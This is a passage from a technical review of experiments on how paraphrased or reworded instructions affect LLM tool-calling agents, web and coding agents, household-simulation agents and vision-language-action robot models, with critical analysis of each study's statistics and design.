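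They measured the effect by comparing pairs of models. If $D_{ab}(w)$ is the accuracy of model $a$ minus that of model $b$ under wording $w$, the pair's spread is

$$S_{ab} = \max_w D_{ab}(w) - \min_w D_{ab}(w).$$

On the molecule questions, the median spread for a pair of models was 0.17 when the models had to decide whether to call a tool, and 0.02 when the prompt already contained the tool's report. A pair has a spread of 0.17 if, for example, one model leads by 10 points under one wording and trails by 7 under another. Random variation is unlikely to explain the difference, because repeating the runs in three of the multiple-choice settings changed no pair's spread by more than 0.019.

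A model's accuracy under a wording depends on how often it makes a call:

$$\mathrm{acc}(w) = a^0_w + c_w\,(a^1_w - a^0_w),$$

where $c_w$ is the share of runs with at least one call, and $a^1_w$ and $a^0_w$ are the accuracies with and without a call. For example, suppose a model is right 99% of the time when it uses the tool and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If a new wording reduces its share of runs with a call from 100% to 70%, its accuracy falls from 99% to about 84%. Yet every call it makes could have the right tool and the right arguments. A test that examines only the calls would miss the problem.

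Much of this sensitivity depends on the setup. The models wrote their calls as lines of plain text. When the researchers switched three of them to their built-in tool-calling formats, they no longer detected any extra spread on the molecule questions. A second version of the tool description also removed the extra spread in the models they tested. But the built-in formats did not remove the sensitivity on tasks where the tools supplied only intermediate results. The five wordings also varied the order of the material and included instructions about the form of the answer, so they were not all simple paraphrases. Removing those instructions helped some models.

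### When developers change the tools

Developers rename parameters, add examples to tool descriptions and introduce new tools after an agent is in use. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tested such changes on Qwen3.5-9B, using 300 tasks based on conversations. Adding outdated examples or marketing language to the tool descriptions lowered the model's score by 1.3 percentage points. Renaming or reordering parameters lowered it by 0.7 points, and adding one similar tool lowered it by 4.7. All the changes together lowered it by 5.0.

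The two smallest effects are about the size of ordinary variation between runs. The researchers ran the unmodified tasks once for each of the four comparisons, and the scores ranged from 75.7% to 76.7%.

These results also call for caution because each task originally came with only one tool, so a changed description could not lead the model to choose the wrong one. The combined test is more informative because it gave the model a second tool. Changing the descriptions and parameters as well lowered the score by only 0.3 points more than adding the tool alone. This is mild evidence that the wording of the documentation matters little when the model has two tools to choose from, but it comes from one model and one added tool.

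Chattopadhyay and colleagues also built a repair step. A program checks whether a call names an available tool and has the required fields in the right structure. If the call fails this check, the model receives a list of the errors and tries again. On 200 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard with heavier changes to the tools, this raised accuracy from 58.0% to 80.5%. In a separate run, trying again without the list raised accuracy only from 59.0% to 61.0%.

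The repair works because most of the failures were malformed or incomplete calls. It can't detect a well-formed call with the wrong date. It also did little for Llama 4 Scout, which often left out the tool's name and whose score rose only from 63.5% to 66.5%. GPT-4o-mini needed repair less because the changes had lowered its accuracy by only 2.5 points.

Strict answer keys distorted these results too. In tests on three other models, 13 calls still counted as wrong after repair, but 11 of them differed from the key only in format or phrasing. For example, one used "regular_season" where the key had "regular season".

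### Calls in ordinary language

Because structured calls break so easily, one option is to have models choose tools in ordinary language instead of JSON. Johnson, Pain and West (2025) tested this in *Natural Language Tools*, where the model writes "yes" or "no" beside each tool in a list. Across ten models, this improved accuracy by 18.4 percentage points and reduced variation in the output by 70%. Somma, Plante and Premji (2026) repeated the experiment with 14 models in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*. They found that accuracy rose by 14.9 points, from 47.4% to 62.3%, but found no reduction in variation.

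The gain from natural-language calls depends heavily on the model. GPT-5 improved by only 1.6 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 33.7 points worse, though its data were incomplete. Two models that could barely produce structured calls accounted for 627 of the 755 errors in the structured condition. Natural-language calls therefore seem most useful for models that struggle with the structured format.

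Natural-language tool calls did little to reduce sensitivity to wording, because there was little to begin with. Somma and colleagues rewrote the instructions in a wordier style, for example changing "Your mission is to identify" to "Serving as Alex's dedicated support assistant". Average accuracy went from 62.4% to 62.2% with natural-language calls and from 46.1% to 48.8% with structured ones. The models had to choose among seven or eight tools, so this is fairly direct evidence that rewording the instructions doesn't make tool choice worse on average. However, the users' messages were not reworded, and the tools took no arguments.

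### The tool or its arguments

When a model makes a call, an ordinary paraphrase seems to change the arguments more often than the tool. In the Berkeley tasks, mismatched argument values accounted for 70–90% of the errors on reworded requests. Even if all the other errors were wrong tool choices, Llama 3.1 70B would have chosen the wrong tool in at most 5.3% of tasks. Most of the changed arguments were probably the same value written differently.

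Experiments on the internals of small models support the same conclusion. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) used example requests to derive a vector, or list of numbers, for each tool, then used these vectors to steer models towards particular tools. Paraphrasing the example requests had little effect on steering accuracy, which fell most when requests were ambiguous. That would make sense if these models' representation of the tool choice depends more on a request's meaning than on its phrasing.

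Errors in tool choice can't always be separated from errors in arguments, because a model that picks the wrong tool will often fill in the wrong arguments too. *ToolRobustBench* therefore traces each failure back to the earliest step that went wrong. Scoring based only on the final mismatch may misclassify the failure as an argument error.

Bug reports collected by Zhou and colleagues show that both kinds of error occur in practice. In one, the description of a log-search tool gave "1h ago" as a default time. Agents chose the right tool and time but copied this phrase into their calls, which failed because the software accepted only forms such as "-1h". In another, a user asked an agent to "summarise the document", and the agent sent the request to a search tool instead of the one meant for whole documents. The developers fixed the problem by rewriting the descriptions so that the model could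 tell the two tools apart.

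## Experiments on multi-step digital tasks

Few experiments on multi-step tasks isolate the effect of rewording. Many change something else along with the wording, and some test systems that are called agents but have no tools.

### Rewording compared with technical faults

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA is a set of 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files or running code. In the airline tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes a bookings database. An earlier review had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26. They used GPT-4o to reword every task five times.

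Most models handled technical faults, such as timeouts, and changes to data and tool formats well. Prompt robustness, measured as a capped accuracy ratio, varied much more. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. The paper shows each model's score only in charts. It describes the newest models as generally modestly better. The latest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all released in April or May 2026.

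Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle real technical failures but stumble over wording. It is less surprising given how mild the faults were. Their program injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then made up to three recovery attempts itself, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent would therefore see a fault in only

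$$0.20 \times 0.70 \times 0.50 \times 0.30 = 2.1\%$$

of its calls. In a run of ten calls, it would have an 81% chance of seeing none.

The rewordings were fairly severe. The main results use a "naturalistic" style that imitates hurried typing, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The researchers also defined a milder style, limited to changes such as synonyms and formality, which would have tested paraphrase more cleanly. Typos may account for part of the drop, since they hurt models' performance more than rewording did in the single-call tests by Zhou and colleagues.

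Some of the published examples also change the task. One GAIA question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. In an airline example from a stronger paraphrasing style, "3 checked bags" becomes three bags "with me", which could mean hand luggage. GPT-4o had instructions to preserve all the information, but the protocol describes no check that it did so, only the removal of formatting debris and of texts shorter than ten characters.

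There are several possible reasons why rewording hurt results more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that airline tools leave little room for error, because most readings of a request lead to similar calls. On the open web, a slightly different reading can start a different search, and later steps build on its results. This is plausible, but they don't compare individual runs to confirm it. An airline agent can also ask the customer what a message meant. And GAIA requires a nearly exact match with a stored answer, so a rewording that makes the required format less clear could cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

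Prompt robustness also slightly understates how stable agents are. Chance pushes the ratio above 1 about as often as below it, but the cap at 1 removes only the increases. If the uncapped ratio has a standard deviation of 0.10 from chance alone, an agent unaffected by wording would score about 0.96 on average. With only 26 airline tasks, each one changes accuracy by almost 4 percentage points, so small differences between models on τ-bench mean little.

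### A fall of 14 runs

Gupta tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original requests and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with the most heavily altered ones. With GPT-4o, the number of successful runs fell from 152 to 142.

Gupta attributes the decline to brittleness under paraphrasing, but the experiment can't show that. The lighter condition changed requests with synonyms, new date formats and reordered constraints. The heavier condition added paraphrases, irrelevant information and mid-task corrections. Half the runs in every condition also had injected faults, which could have interacted with the changes to the requests.

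The small number of tasks is another problem. Each task accounts for eight of the 160 runs, so if two tasks went from always succeeding to always failing, successes would fall by 16, more than the drop Gupta observed.

The benchmark also compared two ways of running a model. ReAct alternates reasoning with actions, and Reflexion adds a stage in which the model reviews its failures. In the heavier condition, ReAct's successful runs fell from 78 to 72 out of 80, and Reflexion's fell from 77 to 69. Gupta concludes that simpler agents are more robust, but the declines differ by only two runs.

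Results by domain could have indicated whether longer tasks are more vulnerable, but Gupta's figure for travel does not fit the stated design. Gupta reports that a ReAct agent without injected faults succeeded 100% of the time at scheduling, which took about two calls, and 87.5% of the time at travel, which took more than five. With five travel tasks, each run twice at each level of rewording, no whole number of successes gives 87.5%.

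### When the tracking software misreads the request

Developers often surround a model with software that tracks its progress, and rewording a task can cause errors in that software even if the model interprets the new wording correctly. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) describes a clear case of this.

The experiments simulate purchasing projects in which the user gives the agent a plan of, say, 15 steps and then works through it over 44 turns. The user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and sometimes mentions a finished step again. The agent must perform each eligible step exactly once, when asked. In the main experiments, it performs a step by writing a receipt line with the step's code and a new work-order number, not by calling a tool. The whole project fails if the agent misses or repeats a single step.

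The researchers compared four ways of keeping track:

1. The agent has only the plan and the conversation.
2. It also sees an accurate checklist at every turn.
3. A program works out which step the user means and tells the agent what to do, for example that the step is already done.
4. The same program also blocks any action that breaks the plan.

Another model then rewrote the user's requests. The table shows how often Qwen3-235B, without extended reasoning, completed a project correctly, based on 64 projects per cell.

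| Tracking method | Usual wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 41% | 50% |
| Checklist | 62% | 61% |
| Instructions | 92% | 58% |
| Instructions and blocking | 100% | 78% |

The program still identified the right step for 97.7% of the rewritten requests. Each project contained 19 such requests, so randomly distributed errors at that rate would affect about 36% of projects. But nearly all the actual errors came from a single rewriting, in which "place the main equipment order" became "the major equipment acquisition". The program mistook this for a neighbouring step that also involved equipment and reported that the step was finished or blocked. The agent acted on that report, so the order was never placed.

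The program matched requests to steps by calling Qwen3-235B, the same model that ran the agent. The model chose the right step when it read the phrase in the ordinary conversation, so the context or the instructions in the matching prompt probably caused the failure. An operator who saw only the missed order could easily conclude that the model had misunderstood the user.

Mismatched steps account for most of the failures when the program could block actions. Of the 14 projects that failed under the new wording, 12 contained a missed step, and in 11 of those the program had named the wrong step when the first omission occurred. Mismatched steps account for less of the decline with instructions alone, where 27 projects failed but only 12 contained a missed step.

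The test was too small to rule out moderate sensitivity to wording in the conversation and checklist methods, as the 95% interval around the 41% success rate runs from 29% to 53%. In a gentler test, which switched between two sets of stock phrasings instead of using new ones, success with the conversation alone was 30% under one set and 33% under the other. With blocking, success was 98% and 97%.

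### One message at a time

Zhang and colleagues also isolated the effect of a single message in a long task. They took moments from recorded projects when the user brought up a finished step, and they changed only the user's latest message. They sampled eight replies to each version, so the results are rates instead of single outcomes.

Qwen3-235B repeated the finished step in 21% of replies when the user requested it again with a new work-order number, in 35% when the user asked it to confirm that the step "has been taken care of", and in 16% when the user asked for a status update. These messages differ in meaning, so they are not paraphrases, but the right action in each case is to leave the finished step alone.

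Much of the problem came from the receipt lines. In 78 of 91 replies examined in which the model repeated a step after a request for confirmation, it first stated that the step was complete and then wrote a new receipt line, apparently as proof. With real tools, the repetition rates for the three messages fell to 9%, 8% and 0%. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B repeated a step in 47% of replies to the new request when it used receipt lines, but in 2% when it used tools. An experiment that treats text as an action can therefore greatly overstate how often wording would cause a real action.

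### Do later steps drift?

In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) compared intermediate steps as well as final answers, because a final answer gives little information about how a rewording affected the run. They changed the questions in five ways, all intended to preserve the correct answer. Two changed the wording, by paraphrasing the whole question or replacing a few words with synonyms. The other three reordered sentences, changed the layout or added an irrelevant sentence.

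The study tested ten models on three benchmarks: the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Each model answered with both ordinary step-by-step reasoning and ReAct. These combinations, plus eight extra tests of different paraphrase generators, made 68 configurations.

For each kind of change, Zhang and Guo calculated an inconsistency rate, IR, the share of questions for which the model's final answer differed from its answer to the original. They then compared the two groups of changes:

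$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{IR}_{\text{paraphrase}} + \mathrm{IR}_{\text{synonym}}}{2} - \frac{\mathrm{IR}_{\text{reorder}} + \mathrm{IR}_{\text{layout}} + \mathrm{IR}_{\text{distractor}}}{3}.$$

Paraphrases usually alter more characters than layout changes do, so the researchers also matched the two groups by edit distance. After matching, paraphrases changed the answer 19.7 percentage points more often than layout changes did. Paraphrases changed the answer more often in 64 of the 68 configurations.

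The study has no rerun baseline, so it can't show how many of the changed answers were due to chance. This matters less for the gap between paraphrases and presentation changes than for the individual rates, because chance affects both groups. The quality of the paraphrases is a more serious concern. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, wrote most of them, and Qwen2.5-7B judged whether they preserved the meaning. The presentation changes came from fixed rules that kept every number and question word. If the small model sometimes changed the problem and the judge missed it, the error would raise the rate of changed answers only for paraphrases. Matching by edit distance does not solve this, since replacing one word can change a question completely.

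The gap also depends heavily on which models took the test. Without the Qwen models, the average over the remaining 48 configurations was 11.1 points. The other 20 must therefore have averaged about

$$\frac{68 \times 19.7 - 48 \times 11.1}{20} \approx 40 \text{ points}.$$

A general weakness of language models would not explain why the gap was nearly four times as large in one family.

Changing the model that wrote the paraphrases also changed the pattern. On eight configurations, Zhang and Guo compared the gaps from Qwen2.5-3B's paraphrases with those from MiMo-v2.5-Pro, a commercial model. The correlation was only 0.34, which is indistinguishable from zero with eight points.

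### The held-out model and the second judge

Zhang and Guo predicted that the gap would appear mainly when a capable model worked on a manageable task. They tested this on Qwen2.5-14B, which they had held out of the main analysis. The gap averaged 1.1 points in the four configurations where they expected one and 0.4 points in the two where they did not. It was positive in three of the four, but if positive and negative gaps were equally likely, at least three would be positive 31% of the time.

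The paper combines the new results with 28 earlier ones and treats the prediction as confirmed because the combined difference is significant. Nearly all of that difference comes from the earlier results, where the average gap was 13.0 points in the favourable group and −1.6 in the other.

Those earlier results are also hard to reconcile with the main finding. Only 14 of the 28 had a positive gap, but 64 of the 68 did in the main analysis. If the 28 are among the 68, both counts can't be right unless the researchers measured the gap differently.

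In another check, a second model reassessed 1,486 of the original judge's decisions. The two judges' agreement was 0.50 by Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. Agreement was no higher on GSM8K, where it should be easy to tell whether two final answers are the same number. Under the second judge, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 configurations. The finding that wording matters much more than presentation therefore depends heavily on which model judges whether an answer has changed.

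The step-by-step analysis used runs by Qwen2.5-14B. The model's first step was about equally close to its first step on the original question, whichever way the question had changed. In later steps, its written thoughts strayed further from the original run after a change in wording than after other kinds of change. The difference in similarity was 5.6 points at the second step, 9.3 at the third and 8.8 at the fourth. Zhang and Guo call this "stealth divergence" and warn that a monitor watching for a different action could miss it.

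There is little sign that this pattern did any harm. The same model's answers showed a gap of only about 1 point, so the additional drift in its thoughts rarely led to a different answer. The divergence also lasted only 0.17 of a step longer on average. In the main group of models, it lasted 0.38 of a step longer on GSM8K, but the researchers found no reliable difference on MATH or HotpotQA.

We can infer little from these results about plans made of tool calls. Most of the tasks were arithmetic, algebra or reading, and the HotpotQA questions came with their evidence. Explaining a sum in different words is not a different action in the way that searching for a different flight is.

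### An "agentic" test without tools

In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà and colleagues asked seven models to solve 19 problems in science, mathematics and economics step by step, without tools. Each problem had eight versions, including a paraphrase, a shorter version and one set in a business context. They used embeddings to score each solution's similarity to a reference solution, and counted a model as stable on a version if its score changed by less than 0.05.

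By that measure, stability ranged from 27.0% for gpt-oss-20b to 79.6% for Qwen3-30B. Embeddings can miss a changed number, so the scores do not measure whether the answers were right. A model could also score as stable while making a different mistake each time, if its answers stayed equally far from the reference solution.

Chance and output limits may account for part of the instability. Each model ran only once per version, at a temperature of 0.7, so the "identity" baseline is a poor measure of random variation. The models could write at most 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off those that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1 and the gpt-oss models.

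The paper's main conclusion is that larger models are less robust. Its own figures are mixed:

| Family | Smaller model, stable | Larger model, stable |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| Hermes | 50.7% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss | 27.0% | 64.5% |

The larger model was more stable in two of the three families. But when measured by the average size of the change in score, it did worse in the Qwen3 and Hermes families and better in the gpt-oss family.

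One version added contrasts with other scenarios or common misconceptions. It was the only version that lowered every model's average score, and it lowered the score of gpt-oss-120b by 0.45. De Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge that adding these contrasts does not strictly preserve meaning, and they include the version as a stress test.

### How people really ask for code

Studies of coding agents provide better evidence about how people ordinarily write requests. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon et al., 2026) compares the requests in standard coding benchmarks with requests from SWE-chat, a public collection of more than 6,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. It uses the 718 SWE-chat requests that opened a session and asked for a software change.

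About 87% of real users' requests were casual, whereas 94% of the benchmark problems were formal. In 88% of cases, users only stated the problem, with at most a little context such as a link, compared with 7% of benchmark problems. The benchmark problems more often included steps for reproducing a fault or a description of what the software should do instead.

Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 381 benchmark tasks, varying information and style separately while keeping the repository and the reference solution the same. Another model checked each rewrite for changes in meaning or technical details, and the researchers compared samples of its judgments with those of human annotators.

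Realistic requests lowered the share of solved tasks by an average of 6.4 percentage points across seven models. The drop ranged from 4.0 points for MiniMax M3 to 8.0 for two DeepSeek models. These requests were more casual and less informative, so the drop does not measure the effect of wording alone. In separate comparisons, style had small effects that varied by model. For bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour raised the success rate by about 8 points, but adding reproduction steps or details of the user's system did not measurably help.

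This is stronger evidence than a test with invented typos would give, because the casual style is based on real requests. When a developer writes "this crashes on empty input, fix it", the informal wording does little harm, but leaving out what should happen instead may do more.

However, Kim and colleagues used only the first message from each SWE-chat session, which shows how different people ask for different things but not how often one person rewords the same request. A user who rephrases a request after a failed attempt would do so later in the session. None of the experiments here used records of users rewording a request, so the success rates under generated paraphrases do not estimate how often real users would have trouble.

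### Changing the information

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) changed the information an agent received instead of just the wording. They altered the user's message, the procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions by removing necessary details, inserting irrelevant ones or introducing errors. They tested ten models on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers professional work such as banking and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers tasks across several software applications.

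On Toolathlon, the average success rate fell from 25.0% to 18.4%. It fell from 34.0% to 29.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol and from 32.0% to 28.3% for Claude Opus 5. Removing information from the user's message lowered success far more than any other change. The agent could still succeed by asking for the missing information, so this drop partly reflects a failure to ask.

Changing the meaning of tool descriptions also affected performance more than changing their wording. In a closer study of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, making a description false lowered success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. The tool still ran without an error, so the agent had no warning that it had misunderstood the tool. Zhou and colleagues found almost no average loss when they reworded descriptions without changing their meaning.

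### Web and computer-use agents

Studies of agents that operate websites or whole computers have mostly tested changes to the agents' surroundings. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* similarly observes that robustness studies of agents in general tend to vary things like prompt templates, interfaces and environments more than the user's instruction.

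*WAREX* (2025) simulated unreliable networks, failing servers and slow-loading page scripts. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, network errors cut one success rate from 12.4% to 3.7%, and a mitigation raised it to 7.1%. *StressWeb* (2026) changed what actions on a page meant. Some agents, including one based on GPT-5.2, gave up sooner than usual, and others kept repeating actions that no longer worked. Xu and colleagues describe AgentHijack, another benchmark, which exposes computer-use agents to visual disruptions and unexpected operations.

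An agent that recovers from a failed page load may still misread a reworded request, so these results can't replace a paraphrase test. Among the experiments here, the GAIA results come closest to such a test for web agents. But GAIA's tasks mostly involve finding information, and its scores are based on the final answer. It does not show whether an agent on a live travel site would choose the same flight, or pay for it only once, if the user worded the request differently.

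## Experiments with household and robot tasks

Simulated households allow a cleaner test of wording than the open web because their instructions come from fixed templates. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, an agent moves around a room, opens cupboards and carries objects. A typical template is "put a [item] in [place]". A researcher can reword either the action or the object names, keep the other fixed, and see which change makes the agent fail.

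*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* introduces ALFWorld-Para, a benchmark built this way. It rewords the action in nine ways, such as "set a book in the sidetable" and "could you put a book in the sidetable?" It rewords the objects in two ways, by adding a detail ("a hardcover book") or using a synonym ("a novel"). Counting "unchanged" as an option for both the action and the objects gives 10 × 3 combinations, or 29 without the original, so the 226 instructions produce 6,554 rewordings.

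### Synonyms do most of the damage

The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, trained on ALFWorld tasks through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. They also tested five general models with 7 to 24 billion parameters that received only a prompt. Rewording reduced every model's success rate by 21% to 52% of its original value.

The table shows success rates for two models trained on ALFWorld, named after their training methods, and two general models. The middle columns group the rewordings by their effect on the object names, whether or not the action wording also changed.

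| Model | Original request | Same names | Detail added | Synonyms | All rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO-7B | 95.8% | 89.2% | 86.8% | 12.1% | 61.8% |
| PPO-1.5B | 56.5% | 45.7% | 34.6% | 2.9% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.1% | 77.5% | 72.9% | 31.7% | 60.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3-24B | 80.7% | 76.5% | 72.0% | 44.2% | 63.8% |

GiGPO-7B handled new verbs and sentence forms well but almost always failed when the objects had new names. Its overall figure of 61.8% therefore depends heavily on the benchmark's design. Synonyms appear in 10 of the 29 types, and the same agent would have looked much more robust if fewer types had contained them.

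Among the action rewordings, questions and hints caused the largest drops in performance. Some of those failures are excusable, because a question like "is the book in the sidetable yet?" is not clearly a request to move anything.

### Knowing the word and acting on it

The researchers tested whether the synonym failures occurred because training on a few templates had reduced the models' ability to match synonyms, such as "novel" and "book". They gave each model a synonym and the complete list of ALFWorld's object labels, and asked which label the synonym referred to. Guessing would be right 1.2% of the time. The 7B models were right almost 80% of the time, and reinforcement learning had made hardly any difference. The 1.5B models were right about 50% of the time.

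Gaps in this knowledge explain only part of the failures. "Put a novel in the end table" contains two synonyms, and a model with an independent 78% chance of knowing each would know both 61% of the time. GiGPO-7B succeeded 89.2% of the time when the names stayed the same, so it would be expected to succeed on about 54% of such requests, but its actual rate was 12.1%.

The researchers then checked whether the agents failed to find the objects or found them but did not pick them up. They calculated how often an agent picked up the target at steps where it had already seen the target but not yet picked it up. For the trained agents, the rate was over 90% with the original names and between 20% and 56% with synonyms.

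These rates are shares of steps rather than episodes, so a few long failures could make them low. Suppose an agent picks up the target at the first opportunity in nine episodes but ignores it for 30 steps in a tenth. Its rate is 9 out of 39, or 23%, although it took the object in 90% of episodes. But the trained 7B agents also failed often, typically succeeding in under 20% of tasks with synonyms.

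The agents could therefore match a synonym to its object when asked directly, but they often passed over the object during a task. The researchers attribute this to the agents not seeing every label during a task. The quiz showed all the labels at once, whereas an agent looking for a novel may find a book while several drawers are still closed, and one of them might contain something labelled "novel".

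### When to settle for the book

Their remedy, BINDIntent, is a small program that makes this decision for the agent:

1. It picks out the object words in the request, such as "novel" and "end table".
2. At each step, it compares each word with the labels seen so far, using embeddings built from a database of word relations, and finds the closest. At first it accepts only an exact match, but it becomes more lenient with every step.
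3. It estimates the probability $p$ that an unseen object would be a worse match than the best one so far. To do this, it assumes that the distances $d$ between the word and the labels follow a Weibull distribution, $\Pr[d > z] = e^{-(z/\eta)^{\beta}}$, and infers the scale $\eta$ and shape $\beta$ from the distances it has observed.
4. It treats each of the $k$ unexplored containers as one chance of finding something better. The probability that the best match survives them all is $P = p^k$.
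5. It sets the total probability of having settled on a match by now to the highest value of $P$ so far. Once it has settled, it puts the object's label into the request in place of the user's word.

Suppose $p$ is 0.9. With ten containers unexplored, $P$ is only 0.35, so the program will probably wait. If it does wait and $P$ then jumps straight to 0.81, its value with two containers left, the program settles with probability $(0.81 - 0.35)/(1 - 0.35) \approx 0.71$.

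BINDIntent raised GiGPO-7B's overall success rate from 61.8% to 77.4%. Success rose from 12.1% to 57.6% on requests with synonyms and hardly changed on requests with unchanged names. The agent itself was the same, so this is good evidence that it could already do many of the tasks with synonyms and had failed them because of the unfamiliar word.

A version that never waited and always chose the closest object seen so far reduced GiGPO-7B's overall success to 54.1%, because it replaced words before the agent had found the right object. Asking the agent's own language model to choose a match or wait did better, at 65.3%, but needed an extra model call for each decision, whereas BINDIntent added about 0.4 milliseconds per step.

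The researchers repeated the experiment in ScienceWorld, a simulation of science tasks, with four trained 7B agents. Synonyms again lowered scores the most, from an average of 50.9 to 29.9, while new action wordings had almost no effect. BINDIntent helped less in ScienceWorld, adding 7 to 10 points on requests with synonyms.

### Synonyms in plain view

Experiments with robot arms can test whether hidden objects are to blame, because a robot working on a tabletop does not need to search cupboards and drawers. In *LIBERO-Para*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of five vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks that share a starting scene, so only the instruction tells the robot which task to do. They crossed ten kinds of action rewording with three kinds of object rewording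 to produce 4,092 instructions of 43 types.

The success rate fell by 22.8 percentage points for the most robust model, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 (from 98.8% to 76.0%), and by 51.9 points for the least robust, VLA-Adapter (from 98.2% to 46.3%). Replacing object names with synonyms again lowered success the most. One version of OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 90.0% of the time when the instruction used the object's original name and 41.7% of the time when it didn't. Training the same model on four times as many tasks didn't help.

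Hidden objects therefore can't be the whole explanation. A simpler explanation that fits both benchmarks is that the models' training used only one name for each object. Chanyoung Kim led both studies, so their agreement is not independent, but Li and colleagues provide an outside check. Their robot paraphrases, filtered by a language-model judge, were supposed to keep every object reference. On the same ten tasks, those paraphrases lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 10.4 points, compared with about 33 in LIBERO-Para.

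Average success can also hide a model's reliance on easy rewordings. Kim and colleagues therefore propose PRIDE, a score that gives more credit for difficult ones. Each paraphrase $i$ has a distance $PD_i$ from the original, based half on how far the key words have moved in meaning and half on how much the grammar has changed. If $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

$$\mathrm{PRIDE} = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_i y_i\, PD_i}{\sum_i PD_i}.$$

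VLA-Adapter scores 36.1 by this measure, below its plain success rate of 46.3%, so its successes came mainly on easier paraphrases. The distance is only a rough guide to difficulty because it is based on embeddings of word meanings, which can miss a small change that matters.

### Wrong task or bad execution

A robot that fails after an instruction is reworded may have attempted the wrong task or carried out the right one badly. To tell these apart, Kim and colleagues averaged the paths of successful runs and measured how far each failed run strayed from that average. They counted a failure as a planning error if it strayed further than any successful run. Between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures met this criterion, depending on the model. These figures probably overstate the share of misread instructions, since a robot that drops the bowl and then searches for it also strays far from the average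 path.

Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for the intended task in the robot's movements. For each paraphrase, they recorded the short burst of movement $a^p_n$ that the model produced. They then gave the model the original instructions for all ten tasks in the same situation and recorded those movements, $a^c_{n,j}$, too. Their score is the share of the $M$ cases in which the paraphrase's movement was closest to that of the right task, $y_n$:

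$$\mathrm{Retrieval@1} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{n=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\min_{j} D(a^p_n, a^c_{n,j}) = y_n\right].$$

π0.5 (a large model with varied training) scored 0.94, VLA-Adapter 0.68 and SmolVLA 0.52, compared with 0.10 expected by chance. SmolVLA completed only 4.5% of LIBERO-Para's tasks, so it often started to move in roughly the right way and still failed. Yin and Zhang conclude that the models understand paraphrases but fail to turn that understanding into action. That conclusion is too strong for the two smaller models, VLA-Adapter and SmolVLA, whose movements were closest to a wrong task in about a third and about half of cases, respectively.

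They also intervened inside VLA-Adapter. While the robot acted on a paraphrase, they replaced the language model's output with its output for the original instruction, just before the last stage of action generation. Success rose from 60% to 96%. This locates the problem in the language model's output but does not show that the output for the paraphrase held the right meaning, because the replacement supplied the right answer.

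A second intervention is more convincing. Yin and Zhang used eight of the tasks to estimate 32 directions in which paraphrasing tends to shift the language model's output. They then removed the components along those directions while the robot did the other two tasks. In 20 episodes, success rose from 55% to 90%. Nobody supplied the right answer this time, so the information needed to act must have survived the rewording. Removing 32 random directions did not bring the robot's movements closer to those it made under the original wording.

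In *CoBoVLA*, Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal (2026) built a robot model whose misreadings of an instruction can be observed. One part translates the instruction into a short code, and the parts that move the robot receive only this code. On LIBERO-Para, the model succeeded 91.0% of the time when a paraphrase produced the right code and 27.2% when it did not. When "sideboard" replaced "cabinet" in "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", 32 of 34 paraphrases produced the code for putting the bowl on the plate.

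Misreadings accounted for 59.7% of this model's failures, well below the shares that Kim and colleagues inferred from robots' paths. The figures come from different models, but they suggest that a robot's path alone is a poor way to judge whether it misunderstood an instruction. The coded model's overall success rate was 81.1%, after training on 27,222 generated paraphrases. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports a provisional 82.2% for another model, UnifoLM-VLA-0, which was not trained on the test's paraphrases. The benchmark also ranks models differently for robustness to wording and robustness to visual changes, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other.

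### Agreement without reading

A robot can also react identically to every paraphrase because it ignores the instruction. To see how often this happens, Li and colleagues compared the language share, the part of a robot's success that depends on having the right instruction, with the effect of using one paraphrase throughout an episode. The table shows some of their results on different sets of LIBERO tasks.

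| Robot model | Tasks | Language share | Effect of a paraphrase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 97% | −38.0 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 100% | −36.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 100% | −10.4 |
| π0.5 | Goal | 100% | −7.2 |
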